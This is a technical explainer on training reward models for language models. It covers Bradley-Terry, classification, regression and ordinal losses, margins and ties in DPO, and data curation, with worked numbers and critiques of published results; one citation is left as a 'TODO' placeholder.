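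The gaps between scores are only slightly more meaningful than the scores' levels. If replies with an apology win 90% of comparisons against replies without one, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Estimating that win rate takes many comparisons, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets usually contain only one for each pair of answers. A single win is compatible with a gap of 0.8 or of 8, and the loss on that comparison alone is always lower for the larger gap. If annotators are unanimous about a whole class of pairs, no finite gap minimises the loss, and the learned gap depends partly on when training stops.

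The gaps between scores stay limited because the network has to score similar answers similarly, so it pools evidence across pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with the use of the Bradley-Terry model in chatbot leaderboards. One leaderboard ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In reward modeling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model then has to score new answers.

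Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network working from embeddings (numerical summaries of the prompt and answer) can still recover the differences in reward, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth true reward. But their bound on the error in a difference has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is roughly the chance that one answer wins. That term is about 25 times smaller when one answer is a 99% favourite than when the two are evenly matched, so the guarantee is weakest for the most lopsided pairs.

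Whitfill and Slocum compared the score gaps with what their labellers would pay for the better answer. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the dollar amounts had a squared error 56% lower than one trained on comparisons. This shows that the amounts contained something to learn, though part of the difference could be due to units, since comparisons contain no information about how many dollars a point of score is worth.

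All of this assumes that one score per answer can describe people's preferences, which is false if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when the assumption fails, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in those probabilities was 0.028 when the Bradley-Terry assumption held and 0.066 when it did not. More data reduced the second error only slowly, because part of it comes from the model's form.

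A good fit doesn't prove quality either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even where careful thought would have reversed the choice. The label also doesn't include a reason, so training captures only which answer won and not which qualities decided the choice (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). If the polite email is also the longer one, the model has to learn from other pairs whether politeness or length mattered.

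### When the right order is enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the ranking. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Squaring or stretching the scores doesn't change the choice as long as better answers still get higher scores. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and argue that reward modelling should aim for it, which would make the Bradley-Terry loss one option among several. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the model orders a pair correctly when the error in its estimated reward gap is smaller than the true gap.

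Sun and colleagues instead propose an ordinary classifier. It takes one answer at a time and predicts whether that answer won or lost its comparison, and its log-odds serve as the score. Because the training examples are no longer paired, developers can use any standard classification method, including decision trees.

Even when a pair is already in the right order, shifting both scores by the same amount can change the classifier's loss but not the Bradley-Terry loss. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the classifier's loss is 0.263 for the winner and 0.913 for the loser, because a positive score predicts a win. Moving the scores to 0.4 and −0.4 lowers the total from 1.176 to 1.026 and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The classifier's scores therefore have a zero point, at which an answer is predicted to be as likely to win as to lose. Zero is still not a pass mark, because winning depends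 on the answers used for comparison. An excellent email counts as a loser if it was compared with a slightly better one.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. A gold evaluator supplied the labels. They trained small networks or decision trees on fixed embeddings instead of training the language model. They then used the reward models to pick the best of 500 answers to each prompt and checked the choice with the gold evaluator. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

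The experiments favour the standard loss when labels are carefully checked. They do not cover reinforcement learning. Order consistency is enough for choosing an answer, but not for GRPO, because its advantages can change with the spacing of the scores even when the ranking stays the same.

The same experiments also compared answers to *different* prompts, which fixes the constants that ordinary comparisons leave free. Sun and colleagues found that this improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, as randomly sampled answers usually were. The result is hard to carry over to human annotators, who would have to decide what it means for an email to be better than a medical answer. A gold evaluator can score both, and the higher score decides the comparison. But if the gold evaluator was trained on comparisons within prompts, as most reward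 models are, the difference between those scores is partly arbitrary.

### Comparisons or ratings

To get scores with a fixed level, a builder can train the same architecture on ratings. Regression training minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and the annotator's rating, so a prediction of 2.5 for an answer rated 3 gives a loss of 0.25. Adding a constant to the scores now increases the loss. The regression models of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues produce scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful, so a builder can set a cut-off.

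Comparing the two methods fairly is difficult because most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons. HelpSteer2 contains both. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by preference strength | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry, direction only | 92.7% |
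| Regression, then Bradley-Terry, weighted by preference strength | 93.7% |

Regression beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by 1.5 points, but ratings show how much better one response is than another, and the ordinary model doesn't receive that information. When the Bradley-Terry model also used labels for the strength of each preference, the gap shrank to 0.3 points, too small to mean much on a test of this size. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two matters little if training uses all the information in the labels.

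Further Bradley-Terry training made the regression model slightly worse when it used only the direction of each preference, but raised its score to 93.7% when it also used preference strength. The extra comparisons seem to have helped too, because the same procedure with pairs derived from the ratings reached only 92.9%. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect the two methods to work well together: a model whose scores are close to the true ones will also predict comparisons well.

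The datasets don't match perfectly. The regression models made two passes through ratings for about 10,000 prompts, while the Bradley-Terry models made one pass through the 6,766 pairs left after filtering. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small differences even less reliable.

### Better data for the same loss

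Curating the data has improved scalar models more than changing the loss has. In the same HelpSteer2 experiments, putting back the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most lowered the best model's score from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using every annotation instead of the three most similar ones lowered it further, to 92.3%.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took curation much further in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss, gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs left after filtering.

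People first checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. Language models then labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the result, tested it on the human-checked pairs and searched the unlabelled pool for similar pairs, taking more where the model was wrong or less confident. For each misranked pair, they took up to eight similar pairs. For each correctly ranked pair with a predicted win probability of p, they took 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at 0.69 led to three more.

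Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The researchers used no further human labels for the remaining tens of millions. They kept pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction, sent the others to language models for relabelling, and also checked labels against a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The amount of data alone does not explain this result. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial small set. In another test, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

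Using human annotators was also not enough by itself. The average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what the user seemed to want, and to 74.2 when they followed the full checking procedure. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1.

The improvement is clearest on RM-Bench, where the worse answer in each hard pair has the more attractive style. A 27-billion-parameter model from the previous Skywork generation got 42.1% of these pairs right, which is worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 42.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on that generation's 80,000 pairs, so tripling model size had not helped. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 86.5%. A Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, reached only 70.1%, so the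 data can't explain the whole improvement.

Changes to the loss have been less successful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the variants with modified losses all had lower average scores than the original. They caution that this result holds for one family of models.

The training data also has to resemble the answers that the model will score. Pukdee and colleagues trained small scoring layers on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following. The two safety-focused datasets gave 74.0% and 74.8%, a collection of online forum answers gave 78.4%, and pairs from the same source as the test gave 82.2%. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers, so *CodeScaler* (2026) collects programs that a policy writes during training and pairs those that pass every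 test with those that fail at least one. It also adds correct-looking programs written for a different problem as rejected answers, so that the reward model has to check whether the code fits the question.

### The case for a single number

A scalar model's main practical advantage is that it needs little computation. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues equate to the computation for generating one token. A generative judge that writes an explanation may need to generate hundreds of tokens. The computation for scalar scoring still grows with the number of answers, although *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a model for images and text that scores all the answers in a single pass.

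*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the difference in a full training run. A probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state, took 2.33 hours of judging time on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while an 8-billion-parameter generative judge took 24.98 hours. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher, at 0.643 against 0.594. But the probe had learned from 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, which also graded the policies, so the higher score may come partly from the probe having learned to imitate GPT-4o's grading, though that would not affect the time saved.

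The score can also be used directly as a reward, without extracting a verdict from text. Two answers almost never get exactly the same score, so GRPO rarely gets a group with no learning signal. However, the policy may learn from score differences that are pure noise. If four equally good replies score 2.10, 2.11, 2.11 and 2.12, GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation and gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as for scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8.

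Scalar rewards can nevertheless produce large gains. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their best reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares several answers to each prompt. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, while models trained on the same preference data with three versions of DPO scored about 53. Some of the gain may reflect biases in the grading, such as favoring longer answers, because a language model grades Arena Hard and the trained model's answers on another test were 27% longer than the original's.

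The 2025 Skywork model also remains competitive. In *Skill-RM* (2026), it averages 85.6 on three benchmarks, below a judge with 27 billion parameters (86.2) but above one with 122 billion (84.1). In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), it has the highest average on three benchmarks, but on precise instruction following, such as keeping an email under 80 words, it scores 17.8 points below a judge with written criteria. Scalar models trained on narrower data may not transfer as well. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a scalar model beat a generative one on data like its training set but not on out-of-distribution benchmarks.

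## Fitting a reward model to ordinal labels

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response the annotator preferred, so "slightly better" and "significantly better" train the model the same way. Developers who want to use preference strength have mostly added a constant to this loss or scaled it by a constant. A newer approach starts from a statistical model of how annotators choose a level of preference, and learns the boundaries between levels from the data.

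### Three adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss

Let d be the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. *Llama 2* (2023) introduced the margin loss, which subtracts a margin from d before converting the result to a probability. The paper tested margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for answers labelled significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better, and a smaller set from 1 to 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which multiplies the whole loss by 3, 2 or 1. The soft-label loss assigns a probability to the preferred answer being better, instead of treating it as certain. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values.

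Suppose the model scores the polite reply to the professor 0.8 above the curt one, and the annotator called it "significantly better".

| Loss | Formula | Loss at d = 0.8 | Push on each score | Best gap if all labels agree | Best gap if one label in ten disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | 0.371 | 0.31 | No limit | 2.2 |
| Margin of 3 | −log σ(d − 3) | 2.305 | 0.90 | No limit | 5.1 |
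| Scaled by 3 | −3 log σ(d) | 1.113 | 0.93 | No limit | 2.2 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | −0.95 log σ(d) − 0.05 log σ(−d) | 0.411 | 0.26 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The last column is for a hypothetical set of many similar pairs, in which the polite reply is labelled "significantly better" nine times as often as the curt reply.

Training responds only to the push, so the sizes of the losses are not comparable. The margin and scaled losses both push on this pair at roughly three times the plain rate, but the margin loss's push fades more slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, it is still 0.12, against 0.02 for the scaled loss. The margin therefore raises the best-fitting gap from 2.2 to 5.1, although the labels are still split nine to one.

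Scaling doesn't change that gap because it triples the weight of both sides. The gap changes only when the labels on the two sides differ in strength. For example, nine "significantly better" labels against one "slightly better" label count as 27 to 1, which makes the best gap 3.3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to repeating the stronger pairs in the training data.

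For "significantly better", the soft label initially pushes the scores apart less strongly than the plain loss does, then pulls them together once the gap exceeds log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. For "negligibly better", the target gap is only 0.6. The soft label is the only one of the three adjustments that lets a single label reduce a gap. It also has a natural interpretation if 95% of people would agree with a "significantly better" label, which is the assumption behind Liu, Pan and colleagues' theory.

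The names given to these losses in the literature do not always match their formulas. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", inspired by an earlier reward model, INF-ORM, but the formula multiplies the loss by the margin, so it is a scaled loss. Its weights are 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and neither method provides a way to determine which set is right.

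The evidence for these adjustments is modest. Without a margin, Meta's helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* agreed with 79.1% of the "significantly better" labels and 54.5% of the "negligibly better" ones. Adding a margin improved accuracy on the clearer pairs, where the model was already most accurate, and a larger margin improved it further. Meta dropped the margin from the next generation because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

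In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with 70-billion-parameter models, the margin loss scored 91.5% on RewardBench, the same as the plain loss and 1.2 points below the scaled loss. Compared with the plain loss, the margin loss raised safety accuracy from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered reasoning accuracy from 97.9% to 94.8%.

### A model of how annotators choose a level

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three adjustments require hand-picked constants and that none includes a model of how people assign levels. They propose ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for predicting ordered categories.

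Let s be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, whichever of them won. Suppose an annotator's impression of the gap is s plus some random error, and that the annotator reports whichever level the impression falls into. Thresholds mark the boundaries between levels. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve behind the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the impression falls below a given threshold is σ(threshold − s). The chance of a level is then the chance of falling below its upper threshold minus the chance of falling below its lower one:

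P(level) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

The lowest level has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. The highest level has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. The loss is −log P for the level the annotator chose.

A seven-level scale needs six thresholds. With thresholds at ±0.4, ±1.2 and ±2.5 and a score difference of 1.0, the model gives these predictions:

| Label | Interval for the impression | Probability | Loss if chosen | Push on the difference |
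|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (B much better) | below −2.5 | 0.029 | 3.53 | −0.97 |
| −2 (B better) | −2.5 to −1.2 | 0.070 | 2.65 | −0.87 |
| −1 (B slightly better) | −1.2 to −0.4 | 0.098 | 2.32 | −0.70 |
| 0 (about equal) | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.157 | 1.85 | −0.45 |
| +1 (A slightly better) | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.195 | 1.63 | −0.10 |
| +2 (A better) | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.268 | 1.32 | +0.37 |
| +3 (A much better) | above 2.5 | 0.182 | 1.70 | +0.82 |

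The push is the derivative of log P with respect to s, which simplifies to σ(upper − s) + σ(lower − s) − 1 and is zero at the middle of the interval. A label of "slightly better" therefore moves the difference towards 0.8, and "better" moves it towards 1.85. In this example A is already 1.0 ahead, so a label of "slightly better" *lowers* the difference a little, even though the annotator preferred A. The plain, margin and scaled losses would all raise it.

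The top level has no upper threshold, so its probability is σ(s − 2.5) and its loss is the margin loss with a learned margin of 2.5. The margin loss is therefore less arbitrary than its critics suggest. It is the negative log of the probability that the impression exceeds the margin, so using it amounts to reading "better" as "at least better" and never penalizing a gap for being too large.

HelpSteer2's labels don't quite fit this account of a single annotator's impression, because they are rounded averages and no annotator could choose a tie. A 0 can come from labels of −1, −1 and 1, where the annotators disagreed about which answer was better rather than finding the two equal. The thresholds can still describe how often each label occurs at a given score difference, but the middle interval may not correspond to anything an annotator perceived.

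### The same model on typewriter ribbons

Statisticians applied ordinal regression to preference learning decades before Afsharrad and colleagues, who write that nobody had done so and call their work "the first principled mathematical framework" for training reward models on graded preferences. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties by assuming that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold. This gives the formula above with three levels and two thresholds.

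*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) extended the idea to scales of any length. Its example was a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-level scale, from a strong preference for one ribbon to a strong preference for the other. Afsharrad and colleagues use the same formula, including thresholds that are symmetric around zero. The formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with two levels and to Rao and Kupper's model with three.

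The ribbon data also illustrate why learned thresholds might be useful. The estimated thresholds were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so the interval for a moderate preference was more than three times as wide as the one for a mild preference. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 would have assumed equal steps. The fitted model predicted that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries would strongly prefer the best ribbon to the worst, and 12 did.

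Later work let the thresholds differ between people. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes studies in which some respondents used only part of the scale, and models in which respondents share the same scores but have different thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds to each dataset. A natural extension would be to fit a separate set for each of the two HelpSteer3 contractors, since their labels are distributed so differently.

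A narrower claim of novelty is easier to defend. Agresti estimated five numbers, one for each ribbon's merit, from 300 comparisons. A reward model uses a neural network with billions of parameters to score answers that nobody has compared, which creates a problem that the ribbon study did not have.

### Keeping the thresholds in place

A large network can nearly memorise its training labels. Suppose it places a "better" pair in the middle of its interval, at 1.85. The probability of the correct label is only 0.31, because the interval is narrow relative to the random error. Doubling every score and threshold keeps the pair in the middle of its interval but raises the probability to 0.57. Multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 0.997. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies in the right interval, this scaling drives the loss towards zero, so no finite solution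 minimises it.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without the penalty, both thresholds and scores grew throughout training. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, and when choosing which model to evaluate, the researchers excluded checkpoints saved during the jumps.

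The penalty restrains the scores only indirectly. For a pair labelled "much better", a larger score gap still lowers the loss even if the thresholds are fixed. The scores stay moderate because the same network is also trained to keep the score gaps for pairs with weaker labels inside their intervals. A dataset with mostly extreme labels would restrain the scores less.

The builder can also require the thresholds to be symmetric, so that each negative threshold mirrors a positive one. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this must hold if swapping the two answers reverses the label. If the symmetry breaks, the order in which annotators see the answers is a more plausible cause than the loss aversion or negativity bias that Afsharrad and colleagues suggest, because "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same label on this scale. HelpSteer2 has a small imbalance of this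 kind. Its annotators preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

A third version, the all-threshold loss, does without the probabilities of individual levels. It checks the score difference against every threshold and adds a penalty for each:

loss = Σ −log σ(distance from the threshold, positive on the correct side)

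The intervals in the table determine which side of each threshold the difference should be on. For a label of +2, it should be above −2.5, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 and below 2.5. A difference of 1.0 is on the wrong side of only the 1.2 threshold, and the six penalties add up to 1.79. For a label of −3, the difference should be below all six thresholds, but 1.0 is above four of them. The penalties then total 9.29, compared with 3.53 under the probability-based loss, so this loss penalizes large mistakes much more heavily.

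The sign rule printed in *Beyond Binary Preferences* doesn't match these intervals. It puts the difference for a positive label below the threshold it should exceed, so "slightly better" gets the interval for a tie, "better" gets the interval for "slightly better", and no label gets the top interval. Negative labels get the correct intervals. If the experiments used the printed rule, this loss can perform better than the reported results show.

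### Mixed results on HelpSteer

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared three ordinal methods with the three hand-set adjustments on RewardBench and RM-Bench. That gives 12 average scores for each method, and the table below shows their mean.

| Method | Mean of the 12 averages | Times best |
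|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, but other methods beat it in five of the 12 comparisons, with a different set of methods ahead each time. For example, on RewardBench with Zephyr and HelpSteer2, it scored 76.8% and the soft label scored 80.7%. The other two ordinal methods did worse on average than the scaled and margin losses, so learning thresholds alone was not enough to improve results.

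The gap between the symmetric and asymmetric versions is also hard to explain. Unstable training or chance seems more likely than Afsharrad and colleagues' interpretation that human preferences are symmetric, particularly because every run used the same random seed. The asymmetric version can learn symmetric thresholds too, and its three extra parameters, in a model with 7 or 8 billion, should not lower the score by 3.5 points through overfitting. The main comparison also omits the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods gains from the strength labels.

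A more distinctive benefit is that the model predicts the strength of a preference as well as its direction. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (Early in the paper, Afsharrad and colleagues give a figure of about 85% within one level, but that comes from HelpSteer3's validation data.) In HelpSteer2 as a whole, about 22% of the labels are 0 and another 33% are +1 or −1, so guessing 0 for every pair would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The model clearly does better than that, but by less than a reader might assume from the 72.5% figure alone.

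Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether training an ordinary reward model and fitting thresholds afterwards would give the same predictions, using the margin, scaled and soft-label models. The best of these predicted 16.1% of labels exactly and 48.7% within one level. The researchers conclude that the thresholds and the scores have to be learned together.

These results are worse than always guessing 0, which suggests that the fitting went wrong. The thresholds came from the models' own training pairs, where memorisation can make score gaps unusually large. The margin model came within one level on 77.8% of those pairs but on only 48.7% of new ones. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test and take little extra work.

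### Smaller errors or smaller scores?

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the error margin is how far it scored the worse answer above the better one. On RewardBench, the plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.827, and the symmetric ordinal model made 282 with an average margin of 0.501. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the smaller margin as an 87% reduction in error severity and argue that it makes the model safer to use in reinforcement learning.

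The comparison uses raw scores, which have no common unit. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by 7.6 would reduce that model's average error margin to about 0.50 without changing any ranking. The ordinal model's scores should be smaller anyway because its thresholds are penalized, while the plain Bradley-Terry model has no similar restraint on its scale. In a related run on HelpSteer3, the average scores for chosen and rejected answers stayed between about −2 and 2 on evaluation data.

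The largest errors fell from about 20 to about 2.5, a factor of 8, close to the factor of 7.6 for the average. A simple change of scale would produce this pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

The 35% fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and is the stronger result, although it comes from one pair of models. The scale might not matter much for training a policy with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation within each group. It would matter for methods that combine the raw reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

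### What happens when labels are wrong

The table of pushes suggests how the ordinal loss should handle bad labels. Under the ordinal loss, no label can push on the difference with a force of more than 1, however wrong it is, while the scaled loss gives a mistaken "much better" label up to three times that force. But the ordinal loss has no special way to limit the push from a label that points the wrong way. For example, a −3 on a pair where A is ahead by 1.0 pushes with 97% of the maximum force.

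Afsharrad and colleagues tested the symmetric version by corrupting the HelpSteer2 training labels in two ways. Shift noise moved a label one level up or down at random, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven levels. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy, which was 84.3% with clean labels.

| Share of labels corrupted | Shift noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
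| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shift noise did little harm, but it is an easy test. Moving a label by one level never reverses its direction. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. Shifts up and down are also equally likely, so they largely cancel out, although Afsharrad and colleagues call the noise systematic and credit the thresholds with absorbing it. The experiment did not include an annotator who exaggerates every preference, which would move positive labels up and negative labels down.

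Random noise is a harder test. Three of the seven levels indicate the opposite of any given preference, so replacing 25% of the labels at random reverses about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. Compared with clean labels, replacing 25% lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on RewardBench and left it unchanged on RM-Bench.

These tests covered only ordinal regression, so they do not show that it is *more* robust than the other losses. With shift noise, accuracy rose by 3.8 points when the share of corrupted labels went from 75% to 100%. More corruption is unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size can probably arise by chance between runs. Many of the differences between methods in the main results on HelpSteer are smaller than that, so they could also be due to chance.

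### Strength and ties in DPO

DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to an estimated reward of β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. Any adjustment to the reward-model loss can therefore be applied to DPO too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO. They report that the scaled version did best, but its Arena Hard score was 0.1 points above the plain version's and 0.3 above the margin version's, with uncertainties of nearly three points either way.

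Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, studied the margin version more closely. Their loss is

−log σ(difference in estimated reward − offset)

and they prove that the probability inside it is the chance that a noisy comparison of the two rewards exceeds the offset, which is the "at least this much better" reading again. For most experiments they set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between the answers' quality scores. If people rated two summaries 6 and 3, the offset is log 3, or 1.10. With β at 0.5, the loss treats the pair as evenly matched until training has raised the better summary's probability, relative to the worse one's, to nine times what it was under the reference model. A difference of one point gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO.

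The offset worked best where an automatic classifier supplied the scores. In a task that steered a small model away from toxic text, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut it by nearly half. With 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO closed most of the gap. The summarisation experiment is more relevant to builders with human labels, because its scores came from people using a seven-point scale. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the offset version 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures, and only the 62% is clearly better than even.

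Ties need a different change, because ordinary DPO has to treat one of the answers as the winner. Developers often discard close pairs for this reason. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older ones. The first is Rao and Kupper's. With a threshold of α on either side of zero, and d now the difference in estimated reward, it gives

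P(win) = σ(d − α) and P(tie) = σ(α − d) − σ(−α − d)

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so that equally good answers tie half the time. At a difference of 0.8, the better answer then wins with probability 0.43, ties with probability 0.44 and loses with probability 0.13. The second model, Davidson's (1970), makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of winning and losing. At the same difference, its probabilities are 0.36 for a win, 0.48 for a tie and 0.16 for a loss. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of winning against losing. In both models, training on a pair labelled as a tie pushes the difference towards zero.

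To test this, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They also ran a summarisation task, using an earlier DPO run to identify the ties. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policies worse. Adding them with either tie model avoided this loss, and the policies stayed closer to the reference model.

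This benefit is limited, because the tied pairs prevented some drift but did not make the answers much better, and no person had judged these pairs to be equal. *TODO* (2024) also uses Rao and Kupper's work to include ties in preference training. Extending DPO to all seven levels would only require putting the difference in estimated reward into the threshold model. Afsharrad and colleagues write out the formulas but leave the experiments for later.

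### Margins without strength labels

Most preference datasets have no strength labels, so several methods estimate a margin for each pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates the strength of each preference and uses it as the margin. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, this margin alone brought only minor gains, because the model already separated those answers widely. Combining the margin with soft labels worked better, because soft labels kept the training loss from falling too fast. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin based on the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy.

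Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the model's ability to write. They built a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters, and kept its original output layer so that it could still assign probabilities to text. The margin is

margin = −log P(rejected answer) + log P(chosen answer)

so it is large when the model would have been much more likely to write the chosen answer. The full system beat a plain Bradley-Terry model by 13% at ranking answers, though it also used extra training data that an earlier version of the model had selected.

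Unlike an annotator's "much better", a margin of this kind depends on whether the model's ranking already matches the label. It requires a wide gap when they match and a smaller one when they don't. That helps if the label is wrong but weakens the correction if the model is wrong. The formula also adds up log-probabilities over all the words in an answer, so a long rejected answer tends to get a larger margin than a short one, whatever its quality.

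## Training a generative judge

Any language model that can follow instructions can act as a generative judge without further training. The prompt contains the question, the answers and instructions, and a program reads the verdict from the end of the model's reply. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) adapts its prompt from a chatbot benchmark and removes the option to call a tie. A condensed version follows, with one of the paper's examples and the judge's reply.

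| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers. Consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Compare the answers briefly, then end with A or B in double square brackets. |
| Question | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. |
| Answer A | Dolphin and shark. |
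| Answer B | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. |
| Judge's reply | Answer A names two species but lacks detail. Answer B has more detail, but names three species when the question asks for two. Answer A is more suitable because it does what the user asked. Verdict: A. |

That reply came from a judge trained by Mahan and colleagues. Before training, the same model (Llama 3.1 8B) chose answer B. It went through the six qualities in order and praised B's extra detail under four of them, although the user had asked for only two animals. A prompted judge applies its own standard for a good answer, and training is meant to replace that with the labellers' standard.

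### Fine-tuning on verdicts and critiques

The simplest training route produces an answer-only judge. Each example consists of the prompt and the correct letter, and the loss is

loss = −log P(correct letter | question, answer A, answer B)

If the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.371, the same as in the Bradley-Terry example with a score difference of 0.8. But the judge computes this probability from both answers together, while the Bradley-Terry model computes it from the difference between two separate scores. A pairwise judge can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no scalar model can represent.

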